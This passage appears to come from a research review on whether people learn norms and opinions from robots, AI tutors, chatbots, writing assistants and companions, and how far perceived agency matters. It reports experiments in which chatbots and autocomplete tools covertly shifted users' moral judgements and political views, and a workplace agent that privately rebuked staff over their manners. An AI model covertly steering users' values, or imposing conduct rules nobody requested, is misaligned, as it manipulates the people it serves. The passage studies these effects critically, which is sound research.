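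People also trusted the polite robot more, especially morally (5.1 against 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 7). Across both versions, perceived agency correlated with trust in the robot's performance (0.34) and with moral trust (0.24). Frazier and colleagues conclude that people trust a robot more as they see more agency in it. But politeness raised both perceived agency and trust, which would by itself produce a correlation of roughly 0.1. Some people may also rate everything highly, which would raise the correlations too. Perceived agency can also rise without trust rising, since players thought the cheating robot was more of an agent but less fair.

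Agreement could similarly affect how people see a chatbot. In both experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the AI more and rated its responses more highly when it took their side. This is another reason to be wary of ratings collected only after a machine has given its opinion, though it doesn't show that agreement made the AI seem to have more of a mind.

About half of Colombatto and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT before receiving any advice, and their average ratings of its intelligence were about the same as those of people who rated it afterwards. So receiving advice did not generally make ChatGPT seem more intelligent. But the averages could also match if people who followed the advice came to think more of ChatGPT and those who rejected it came to think less of it. Researchers could check for this by comparing how strongly ratings made before and after the advice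 predict whether people follow it.

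## Tutors and teaching agents

A tutoring program that teaches a pupil fractions can also teach her that good pupils are quick, if it praises her whenever she answers fast. A tutor that seems more like a person might help her with fractions without making her more likely to adopt its attitudes, or the reverse. So test scores alone can't show whether pupils learn norms from a tutor.

### Treating a lesson as a conversation

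The psychologist Richard Mayer and his colleagues developed social agency theory to explain why a tutor with social cues might teach better. In this theory, learners treat a lesson as a conversation if it comes in a human voice or a chatty style. People normally try to make sense of what someone is telling them, so they put in more effort and understand more. The benefit should be clearest on new problems, which learners can't solve by repeating what they heard. According to *The importance of interface agent visual presence* (2007), research based on this theory has emphasised the voices of on-screen characters. *Evaluating Avatar-Based Interactive Learning Versus Audio-Only Instruction Using NIRS* describes a related theory, in which a character's social and emotional cues make learners more engaged and motivated.

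Both theories concern how hard a pupil tries, not whether the pupil agrees with the tutor. A pupil who tries harder to follow a tutor's argument that copying homework is fine may only see the argument's flaws more clearly. Social cues can also distract pupils, who may watch a character's face instead of the diagram.

Friendlier behaviour by a robot does not always help children learn even the subject matter. In *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, the robot Tega told 86 children aged three to eight a story containing six target words, such as "crag" and "antlers". With some children, the robot matched its pitch and speaking speed to the child's. These children smiled and laughed more, but face-reading software rated them as less attentive, and they recognised slightly fewer of the words afterwards. Many children recognised nearly all the words, so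 the test was too easy to be a good measure of which version of the robot taught better.

A friendlier robot is also not necessarily one that seems cleverer, and older children learning words preferred a robot described as able to think.

### Alyssa or a computer program

Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz (2007), in *The Mere Belief of Social Interaction Improves Learning*, kept a virtual figure the same and changed only what people believed about it. Thirty-five college students read a page about how the body produces a fever and then played a children's board game with Alyssa, a woman who worked for the researchers. Each student then put on a virtual-reality headset and saw a figure across a table. A computer program always controlled the figure, but the researchers told some students that Alyssa controlled it and told the others that a program did.

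The students read the figure nine questions, such as why hands and feet get cold during a fever, and heard recorded answers that were correct but incomplete. They then took a written test with the same nine questions and six new ones. Those who thought they had been talking to Alyssa scored an average of 1.2 out of 2 per question, compared with 0.98 for the others. The gap was the same on the new questions, so these students had not just memorised the answers. The gap is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.7, but with so few students the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.4.

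The comparison also had a flaw, which the researchers describe in a later report, *Learning from Avatars and Agents in Virtual Reality Environments*. They had given the figure Alyssa's face and voice to make the story convincing, but the students in the "program" group had played the board game with a different woman. The "Alyssa" group may have found it easier to listen to someone familiar.

Okita and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 37 people, all of whom met the woman whose face and voice the figure used. The effect grew to a *d* of roughly 1.6, which would put about 95% of the "Alyssa" group above the average of the "program" group. Few changes to a lesson make that much difference, so chance probably exaggerated the effect, but a familiar face and voice can't explain it.

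In a third study, 19 people who believed Alyssa was a person read the questions silently and pressed a button when it was her turn to answer. They learned the facts well but were worse at applying them than those who had spoken to her, for example when explaining why a dry nose might mean that a dog has a fever. The researchers conclude that people learn more deeply when they believe they are doing something social, and that believing a person is present is not enough. But reading aloud may help people think about a question whoever is listening. Nobody read silently to a supposed program, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from not speaking.

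Measurements during the sessions fit the idea that people tried harder for Alyssa. Early on, skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose more in the Alyssa group than in the "program" group. The Alyssa group also kept looking at the figure's face while it answered, whereas the "program" group gradually looked away. People in both groups did better on questions during which they had been more aroused, but Okita and colleagues point out that they may have been aroused because they felt they knew the answer.

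These results are hard to reconcile with Reeves and Nass's view that people respond to social behaviour regardless of what they believe about its source. But the belief in question was that a person was behind the figure, not that a program had a mind. Students may have concentrated to avoid looking foolish in front of someone they had just met. A pupil who knows that her tutor is a program doesn't have that worry, however lifelike the tutor is. The recorded answers also could not respond to what the students did, so under the threshold model, belief should have mattered more here than it would with a fluent AI tutor.

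No one in these studies learned a norm. If people try harder for a human listener, they may understand fevers better without becoming more willing to accept that listener's opinion of cheating.

### Engineers on a screen

From the mid-2000s, Baylor, Plant, Rosenberg-Kima and their colleagues used animated teaching characters to try to change attitudes. They designed the characters as role models for young women, many of whom doubted that engineering was for them. The researchers measured stereotypes of engineers, how useful and interesting people found engineering, and self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do something.

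The first of two experiments in *Interface Agents as Social Models for Female Students* (Rosenberg-Kima, Baylor and colleagues, 2008) compared a visible character with a human voice alone. Women who saw the character rated engineering as more useful and more interesting, and were more confident that they could do it. But the character was not obviously more of an agent than the recorded voice, which already came from a person. It may have had more influence because it held the women's attention better, or because it made it easier for them to picture someone like themselves as an engineer.

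The group also varied the characters' apparent age and gender, and how "cool" they looked, with undergraduate women in *Interface Agents as Social Models* (Baylor, Rosenberg-Kima and Plant, 2006) and in the second 2008 experiment. In *Changing Middle-School Students' Attitudes and Performance Regarding Engineering with Computer-based Social Models*, Plant, Baylor and colleagues (2009) gave middle-school girls and boys a female character, a male one or none. The table shows which characters worked best.

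| Experiment | Outcome | Most effective character |
|---|---|---|
| Baylor and colleagues | Stereotypes of engineers | Female |
| | Seeing engineering as useful and engaging | Male |
| | Self-efficacy | Young and "cool", or old and "uncool" |
| Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues | Stereotypes and self-efficacy | Young, female and "cool" |
| Plant and colleagues | Interest, usefulness, self-efficacy and maths performance | Female |

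So appearance mattered, but not consistently. The idea that people learn most from a model who resembles them fits the 2008 results, but it doesn't explain why a male character did more in 2006 to convince women that engineering was useful, or why old and "uncool" characters raised their confidence as much as young and "cool" ones. Perhaps a character who looks like a typical engineer seems to know more about the job. The results for boys fit the resemblance explanation even less well, since the female character also made them less inclined to stereotype. *Changing Attitudes And Performance With Computer-Generated Social Models*, which seems to describe the same experiment or a very similar one with 113 students, also found that the female character tended to work best for both sexes.

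With 113 students in three groups, each group would have had fewer than 40, or about 20 of each sex. Differences between the two characters could easily be due to chance in groups that small. The evidence that having a character improved attitudes compared with having none is stronger, but the characters also delivered a message about engineering, which could have changed attitudes even if the students had only read it on a card.

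Plant and colleagues report that the female character improved students' interest and maths performance by raising their self-efficacy. This is another mediation analysis, and students' confidence was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the improvement. Even if it did, confidence in one's own ability is not a perception of the machine. An old man and a young woman seem equally able to think and choose, so varying a character's age and gender tests whether people learn more from someone who seems similar or expert, not whether they learn more from a machine that seems to have a mind.

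A larger study had no comparison group. Johnson, Ozogul and colleagues (2013), in *Engineering perceptions of female and male K-12 students*, showed 565 American schoolchildren a presentation about engineering lasting about 12 minutes. Four characters, young and old, male and female, each introduced one branch of engineering, and every child saw all four. The children answered the same survey immediately before and after. Afterwards they rejected gender stereotypes more firmly, felt more confident and thought engineering more useful. In elementary school, these three measures and interest in engineering changed by 0.44 to 0.71 standard deviations. In high school, three of the four changed significantly, by 0.19 to 0.32 standard deviations.

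The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this the characters caused. The script dwelt on sports cars, mobile phones and amusement park rides, which might make engineering attractive no matter who described them. One survey item stated that women have the same talent for engineering as men, and a ten-year-old who has just watched two women explain engineering can guess which answer the researchers want. The younger children's answers may have changed more because their views are easier to shape, as Johnson and colleagues expected, or because the children were more eager to please.

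How far these results count as learning norms depends on the question students were asked. Beliefs about women's talent, like the chatbot's false claim about maths, are stereotypes rather than norms. The statement that engineering is open to both men and women is closer to a norm, because it can mean that nobody should keep women out. None of these results show whether students treated other people differently, for example by encouraging a sister who liked building things.

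### A robot that praises effort

Teachers often want pupils to believe that effort matters more than talent. A growth mindset is the belief that people can improve their abilities through effort. It is partly a belief about facts, but it also works as a norm in the classroom, because children learn that they should keep trying and should not be proud of choosing only easy tasks.

Park, Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues (2017), in *Growing Growth Mindset with a Social Robot Peer*, tested whether children pick up a growth mindset from a robot playmate. Forty children aged five to nine took turns with the robot, Tega, at solving tangrams, puzzles in which players fit pieces into a silhouette. Tega ran without a hidden operator. With half of the children, it chose harder puzzles, said things like "if I keep trying, I will succeed", and praised the child for working hard. With the others, it chose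 puzzles no harder than the child's and made neutral remarks such as "I solved the puzzle".

Before and after the game, children heard ten pairs of statements from two cartoon characters and said which character was more like them. One statement in each pair expressed a growth mindset, for example liking school because you learn to be better at things. The table shows the average number of growth statements chosen by the 33 children who completed both tests.

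| Robot | Before the game | After the game |
|---|---|---|
| Growth mindset | 7.63 | 8.06 |
| Neutral | 6.94 | 6.59 |

After the game, the groups were 1.47 points apart, which Park and colleagues report as a significant difference. But nearly half of that gap (0.69 points) existed before the children met the robot, so it is better to compare how much each group changed. One group rose by about 0.4 points and the other fell by about the same amount, a difference that is only just significant (*p* = 0.045).

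The researchers also gave each child a difficult puzzle with no time limit and recorded how the time between moves changed. On average, children with the neutral robot slowed down, while those with the other robot kept a steady pace (*d* = 0.74). The children who slowed down may have been getting discouraged, or they may have been thinking more carefully before each move.

The robot was still there during this puzzle, and the growth-mindset version told children that they were working hard. They may have kept going because it was encouraging them, which would be compliance rather than a new attitude to effort. The mindset questions came after the game and did not repeat the robot's sentences, so they are better evidence of acceptance, but the children had heard the robot recommend effort only minutes earlier. Park and colleagues did not retest them later.

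The two robots differed in what they did, what they said about themselves, what they praised and how excited they looked. Any of these differences could have produced the effect. Praise is a strong candidate, because earlier research found that children persist longer after adults praise their effort rather than their talent. A robot's praise could therefore produce the effect even if the child copies nothing. Researchers could test this by comparing a robot that praises the child's effort with one that only talks about its own.

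The experiment also did not deliberately vary how much the robot seemed like an agent. The more expressive robot may well have seemed livelier and more thoughtful, but the researchers measured only whether children thought it had a growth mindset. The children noticed a difference, but the typical scores for the two robots were only 1.5 points apart on a ten-question scale. So if children's attitudes changed because they recognised and adopted the robot's attitude, this happened even though they barely distinguished the two robots.

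Children may pick up curiosity in a similar way. Park and colleagues cite *Can Children Catch Curiosity from a Social Robot?* (Gordon, Breazeal and Engel, 2015) as evidence that children become more curious after playing with a robot that behaves like a curious companion. A child can learn from such a robot that asking questions is normal, but she may also ask more questions just because the game has become more interesting.

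### Borrowing a robot's phrases

Some children pick up habits of speech from robots they get on with, as children do from their friends. In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) followed 17 preschoolers aged four to six who each met a furry robot for up to eight sessions over about two months. The child and the robot took turns telling stories with characters on a tablet. A hidden operator triggered the robot's recorded speech.

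The robot was a playmate rather than a teacher, which is unusual. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal cite a survey of 101 studies of educational robots, 86% of which presented the robot as a teacher or tutor and only 9% as a peer or beginner.

Several children borrowed the robot's characters and plots without being asked. After the robot told a story about a boy called Micah who played ball with his friends, one child told a new story in which Micah liked the swings and made a friend called Daisy. Some also took up stock phrases, such as "once upon a time" and "see you later, alligator". These phrases are small conventions for beginning a story and saying goodbye, so they are more like norms than the names of objects are.

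The researchers then checked whether children who had a better rapport with the robot copied it more. They measured rapport by how closely a child's use of little words such as "the" and "but" matched the robot's, because adults who get on well tend to match each other in this way. Children with higher rapport scores copied more of the robot's phrases, with a correlation of 0.67 in the first four sessions and 0.73 in the last four. Rapport had no significant link with vocabulary test scores. A child's relationship with a robot may therefore affect which habits she picks up more than it affects how many words she learns.

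The rapport measure is weak, though. Like the copying score, it compares the child's speech with the robot's, so a child who talked more could score higher on both. It also works poorly when someone says little, and five of the children told their stories mostly in silence, moving the characters about and murmuring. Almost all the children said they liked the robot, so asking them directly would not have distinguished those who copied it from those who didn't. With about 15 children, the true correlation could also be much weaker, perhaps as low as 0.2.

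It is also doubtful that the children copied more as they got to know the robot. The paper's abstract says that they did, but on average they borrowed fewer phrases per story in the second half of the study than in the first. The total rose only among children whose robot told stories suited to their level of language. Only five children were assigned to the comparison group, so one or two of them could have produced much of the difference.

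The experiment with 86 children also bears on perceived agency. After retelling the robot's story, children placed pictures of Tega, a baby, a cat, a teddy bear, a computer and other things on a line between a woman and a table. Those who put Tega nearer to the woman had used more of its phrases (a correlation of 0.30 among 67 children). So had those who said they felt closer to the robot (0.27).

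These children had been asked to retell the story, however, so their use of its phrases may partly reflect good memory. The correlations also don't show that seeing Tega as more humanlike made children copy it. When the researchers varied whether the robot matched its voice to the child's, children placed it somewhat differently relative to the other pictures but did not copy its phrases significantly more or less. One would expect this result if some third factor, such as enjoying the story, made children both like the robot and remember its words. But only 24 of the 67 children had heard the matched voice, so an effect had to be about 0.7 standard deviations or larger for the comparison to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it.

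Making Tega's voice more like the child's also made no significant difference to whether children gave the robot a sticker it asked for or agreed to look at an extra picture with it, though the change did affect how cheerful they looked.

### AI tutors

Tutors based on language models can hold much longer conversations than any of these characters, and can comment on how a pupil works as well as on what she gets right. Three randomised trials from 2026 report their main results as scores and grades. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) found that Khan Academy lessons in 18 Tennessee middle schools produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor, and that students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects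 of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at a US university by 0.37 standard deviations.

These results don't show what the students came to think a good student does. A pupil in Sierra Leone could have improved at maths while learning to ask for a hint as soon as she got stuck, or while learning to try twice before asking, and her score might be the same either way. The results also concern the effect of using a tutor, not of making it seem more like a person, so they don't show whether a tutor with a name and a warm manner would be better at passing on either habit.

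## Chatbots, writing tools and companions over weeks and in everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, and many measured uptake minutes after the machine had spoken. But people use chatbots and writing programs for months, and the theories disagree about whether perceived agency matters more or less over that time. If people judge machines as they judge other informants, perceived agency should matter less once they know how often a machine is right. If people learn norms from members of a group, perceived agency might matter more, because a machine that has been around for months may start to seem like one.

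### Five minutes on right and wrong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether short chatbot conversations can change moral judgements for two weeks. They showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does the job badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. In the other four, it made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

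The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. The table shows the average ratings.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
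| Made small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both shifts were statistically significant immediately after the conversation and two weeks later. According to the paper's abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not significant.

The design has a serious weakness, because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway. Suppose a student's settled view is that two of the acts each deserve a 5. On the day of the experiment she is annoyed with her own boss, so she gives the manager a 7, and she misreads the other act and gives it a 3. Two weeks later she gives both a 5. Each rating has moved 2 points in the direction the chatbot pushed, even if the chatbot had no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The average for the small-talk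 acts can hide it, because a 7 and a 3 have the same average as two 5s.

Teng and colleagues respond by splitting the small-talk acts into those people first rated above 5 and those below 5, and comparing each set with the acts the chatbot had argued about. Right after the conversation, ratings had moved more for the acts the chatbot had argued about, whether it argued for leniency (*p* = 0.045) or strictness (*p* = 0.008). So regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the immediate shift.

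It may explain much of the lasting one, though. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the small-talk acts that people had judged harshly drifted down towards the middle, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had made excuses for barely changed. Teng and colleagues see this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets narrowed. They don't report the comparison that matters, which is how far each matched set moved between the first rating and the last.

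Even the immediate shift may come from thinking about an act for longer, rather than from the chatbot's arguments. Participants spent five minutes thinking about an act in some rounds and five minutes on cats and dogs in others, and the extra thought may be enough to make people less sure of an extreme rating. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations about issues such as housing and immigration in which an AI tried to either strengthen or weaken people's views. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but did not strengthen views on average. A chatbot that tried to push moral ratings away from the middle might have failed too.

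It is also unclear how general the change was. Participants rated the same eight acts each time, so nobody had to apply a new standard to a new case. Their ratings of how much punishment each person deserved moved slightly in the chatbot's direction at first, but two weeks later they did not differ reliably overall from the ratings for the small-talk acts. Someone who had really come to think that favouring relatives is a minor fault would presumably want to punish it less.

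Participants found the persuading chatbot about as likable and convincing as the one that made small talk. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, though they didn't ask participants directly. With 53 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in these ratings. The result suggests that a chatbot can shift moral judgements without being especially likable. It is weaker evidence about perceived agency, because both chatbots ran on the same language model and the researchers did not measure how much of a mind people thought either one had.

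### Writing with a biased assistant

Programs that suggest how to finish a sentence are a better test of whether a machine must seem like an agent to influence people. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that mostly suggested text favouring one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey both leaned towards that side.

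*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) found the same in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included whether felons should be allowed to vote and whether the death penalty should be illegal. These questions are closer to norms than most in persuasion research.

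An autocomplete program has no face or voice and doesn't hold a conversation. If it can still change what people think about the death penalty, a machine doesn't need much personality to influence views on what should be allowed. But both sets of experiments tested biased suggestions, not how humanlike the assistant was, so they can't show whether a more humanlike assistant would have had more influence.

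Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* says that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this is because people who accept a suggestion have in effect written the opinion themselves, which can change what they think. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another way this could happen. Writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from those the assistant offered. For example, a teacher with mixed feelings about standardized tests might see only suggestions in favour of them, honestly agree with three, and finish her post more in favour of tests than when she started. The paper says its evidence is not strictly causal, so this is a plausible explanation of the earlier experiments rather than a test of them.

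According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, participants were unaware that their opinions had shifted, and explaining the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. Yet Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that showing people the instructions of a chatbot that was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 policies they tested.

People may see a chatbot as a speaker with a motive but autocomplete as part of the keyboard. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, and are persuaded more as a result. They may be even less inclined to argue with half a sentence suggested by autocomplete. If so, a machine could be harder to resist when it seems less like an agent. But this is speculation, because the two kinds of warning also gave people different information.

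### Borrowed words

Writing tools may also spread language conventions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine text, and that such text favours particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns. If people start using those words when they talk, they have picked up a small convention from a machine, much like the preschoolers who borrowed a robot's "once upon a time".

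Recordings of talks or podcasts from before and after the release of ChatGPT could reveal a sudden rise in words that chatbots use unusually often. But a speaker may be reading a script that a chatbot wrote, without having changed how they talk. Language also changes without machines, and chatbots learned their vocabulary from people, so a word could become more common in both human and chatbot language for the same reason. Comparing the words chatbots use unusually often with synonyms they rarely use would help with some of these problems.

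Even a clear rise would be almost no evidence about the role of perceived agency. Someone can pick up a word from a colleague's email without knowing that a machine wrote it, and the colleague may have accepted it from a list of suggestions without thinking of the program as an agent.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A biased assistant can change opinions in a single writing session. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people to test whether a biased chatbot would change opinions far more over two months. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without saying it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

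Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the three groups were about equal in size, the hidden arguments are unlikely to have had more than about a third of the open conversation's effect.

Some of the gap may be due to timing, because the effect of a conversation fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation faded as much, it would still be 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, about four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

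The hidden arguments probably had so little effect mainly because the chatbot could make them only when someone brought up the policy, and people who want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet don't usually mention tariffs. In the writing experiments, by contrast, everyone wrote about the issue being studied. Glickman and Sharot showed people a program's answers on 300 trials of the same task, and people picked up its bias even though it had little or no personality. The eight-week trial therefore shows only that a chatbot in ordinary use may rarely get to repeat its arguments, not that repetition doesn't work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that AI is very persuasive in studies but that there is no evidence of such persuasion in everyday life.

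That argument applies less well to everyday norms. People may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but they often ask it how to answer a rude message or whether to apologise to a friend. Each answer implies something about how people ought to behave.

The trial also can't show whether people become easier to influence as they get used to a chatbot. The hidden arguments had little effect, even though eight weeks should be long enough to get used to a chatbot. But the people in the third group had also used a chatbot before their open conversation, so familiarity may have contributed to the 21 points. Testing this would have required a fourth group of people who had the same conversation with a chatbot they had never used.

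Chatbots seem to be more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. This might be because a chatbot that replies seems more like an agent, or because it can answer people's objections.

### Following a chatbot's advice

When people ask a chatbot for personal advice, most say they follow it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers made clear that the adviser was a language model and told people to treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said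 they had followed its advice.

The 75.6% is less impressive beside the control group's 59.5%. GPT-4o also gave advice in conversations about hobbies, and most people said they had followed it. Some may have misremembered how much advice they followed, or counted things they were going to do anyway. Random assignment makes the 16-point difference more informative than the 75.6%, but it may also partly reflect how much advice people received, because GPT-4o gave more of it in the personal conversations.

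Most of this advice-taking isn't norm learning, since someone can take up running on a chatbot's advice without thinking that people ought to run. Relationship advice comes closest, because a chatbot that tells a man to ring his younger sister after a quarrel may also teach him that the older sibling should make the first move. Luettgau and colleagues asked whether people had followed the chatbot's advice, but not whether they had come to believe a norm like this.

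Luettgau and colleagues varied how much the chatbot knew about the person, but not how humanlike it was. When GPT-4o had access to people's details and questionnaire answers, the share who reported following its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. People may feel understood by a chatbot that knows about their job and their worries, in which case perceived agency would play a role. The chatbot may also give them more suitable advice, which is the explanation the researchers favour.

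People with more experience of chatbots were also somewhat more likely to follow the advice. Influence may grow with use, but it may also have come first, since people who find a chatbot's advice helpful have a good reason to keep using it.

People can think well of an adviser without changing their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided about a donation after discussing it with an AI, discussing it with another person, or receiving no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and it gave more facts and reasons. But donations did not differ between the three groups. The quality of the reasons may matter more than how people rate the adviser, at least for moral advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few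 people adopted an AI's moral advice when it justified the advice badly.

### Three weeks with a companion

If perceived agency matters more over time, this should be easiest to see with companion chatbots, which companies design to be friends or partners. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 who finished did their assigned activity on more than six days a week on average, and sent in screenshots as proof.

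Chatting with Replika had no overall effect on people's loneliness or social health, or on how much they said their daily task had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group said they wanted company and support more than the other group did, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

Guingrich and Graziano also measured anthropomorphism with 22 questions about how far Replika seemed humanlike, conscious, and able to think and feel. People who anthropomorphised it more tended to say it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. The researchers conclude from a mediation analysis that people who want to connect with others anthropomorphise the chatbot more, and that this increases its effect on their relationships.

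This evidence is weaker than the earlier mediation analyses because nobody randomly assigned even the first link in the chain, the desire to connect. A person who feels that Replika has helped her get on with her brother may think more highly of Replika as a result.

People also attributed some mental states to the word games, perhaps because they treated the game as an opponent. In the mediation analysis, people who scored one point higher on anthropomorphism rated social impact 0.30 points higher for Replika and 0.31 points higher for the word games. A crossword is unlikely to change how someone treats their family by seeming to have a mind, so part of the link may come from people who give high ratings to everything. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the desire to connect predicted anthropomorphism only in the Replika group. This suggests that people who want more connection see Replika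 differently from a crossword, though the same wasn't true of lonelier people. It doesn't show that seeing Replika differently changes anything else.

The study also did not measure whether anyone had learned a norm from Replika, such as a belief about how often friends should get in touch. Participants judged for themselves how much the chatbot had helped or harmed their relationships. They completed a separate questionnaire about social health, on which those who anthropomorphised the chatbot more did not score differently.

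Perceptions seemed to matter slightly more as the weeks passed. The correlation between anthropomorphism and reported social impact was 0.43 after one week, 0.48 after two and 0.52 after three. But with 78 people in the Replika group, each figure could easily be off by 0.15 or more, so the rise may be due to chance.

### Companions that seem to choose

Some people see a lot of agency in a companion even when they know exactly how it works. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. Nine of the women described the companion as a romantic partner. The women had added features such as a long-term memory and a timer that wakes the program while the user is away. The program might then write a note about its day or send her a message.

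The women understood these mechanisms and still felt that their companions made their own choices. They knew they had set the timer, but saw what the companion did after the timer woke it as its own decision. This is partly reasonable, because the code leaves that step to the language model. Their experience also fits the experiment in which a video explaining how language models work didn't change how much of a mind people saw in them.

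So knowing how a machine works doesn't necessarily stop people from seeing it as an agent. It is harder to say whether seeing it that way led the women to learn anything from it. Feng and colleagues report that it affected what the women built for their companions and where they set limits, both of which concern how to treat a machine. A companion could also teach norms about how to treat people. If it writes that it spent the afternoon waiting for a reply, the user may come to feel that it is unkind to leave any message unanswered. A plain reminder such as "you have not replied" would probably not have that effect, so perceived agency might matter here. The study was not designed to test this possibility.

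The researchers recruited the women from social media, where they had posted about their companions, so someone who built a companion and soon lost interest was unlikely to take part. Interviews also can't establish whether adding a memory and a timer made the companion seem more independent, or whether the women added them because they already saw it as someone who deserved a life of its own.

### An agent on the team

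Some workplace machines now tell people directly how to behave. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent could read a team's chats and documents, file bug reports and send people private messages, and its developers had given it a friendly manner. The researchers interviewed 17 employees from 11 teams.

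One of them described how an engineering lead told the agent to "stop talking" in front of the whole team. The agent wrote to the lead privately, thanked them for the feedback and asked them, as a team member, to raise such things in private in future. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot with the group. The employee who told the story concluded, "It has a feeling," and thought the agent had encouraged good behaviour.

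This is one of the clearest examples of a machine stating an injunctive norm in everyday life and getting approval for it. But most managers already know not to criticise people in public. The lead may have learned that the rule also covers the agent, which depends on whether the agent counts as one of the team. We don't know whether the lead later criticised the agent in private. The story is also second-hand, and the lead may have shared the screenshot because it was funny.

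The employee inferred a feeling from the agent's complaint, so in this case a norm made the machine seem more like an agent, just as the cheating robot seemed more like one after it cheated. Someone who saw only that the team believes its agent has feelings and treats it politely might have assumed that the belief came first.

Other employees reacted very differently to the same kind of behaviour. One was "freaked" out when the agent privately objected to the tone of a colleague's sarcastic joke. Another said some people don't like an agent telling them what to do, and a third refused to call it a teammate because teammates are human. Yet the employee who told the story about the lead also approved when the agent asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-member channel to move to a side thread. That request is easy to accept from a machine because it has an obvious practical purpose and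 doesn't depend on anyone's feelings.

These reactions fit the idea that people accept correction from a machine more readily if they see it as a member of the group. But Qadri and colleagues chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't, so the interviews can't show how common each reaction was. The teams also differed in ways other than how they saw the agent. One team named it and called it "she", perhaps because it had already proved useful to them. The company could have learned more by giving randomly chosen teams a version with a plainer manner, having both versions make the same requests, and counting how often people complied.

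## What the evidence implies for disclosure, design and law

A government worried about what chatbots teach people could require companies to tell users that they are dealing with a machine or to make the machines less humanlike, or it could regulate what the machines teach. Which of these would work depends on where the influence comes from. Disclosure protects people's values only if they are less influenced by something they know is a machine. Making chatbots less humanlike protects them only if people are swayed by the human manner rather than by the advice itself or the machine's reputation for being right. Regulating content works only if the advice matters and somebody can be trusted to judge it.

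By December 2026, the European Union, China and California all had laws in force that cover some conversational AI, and these laws combine the proposals differently.

### Telling people it is a machine

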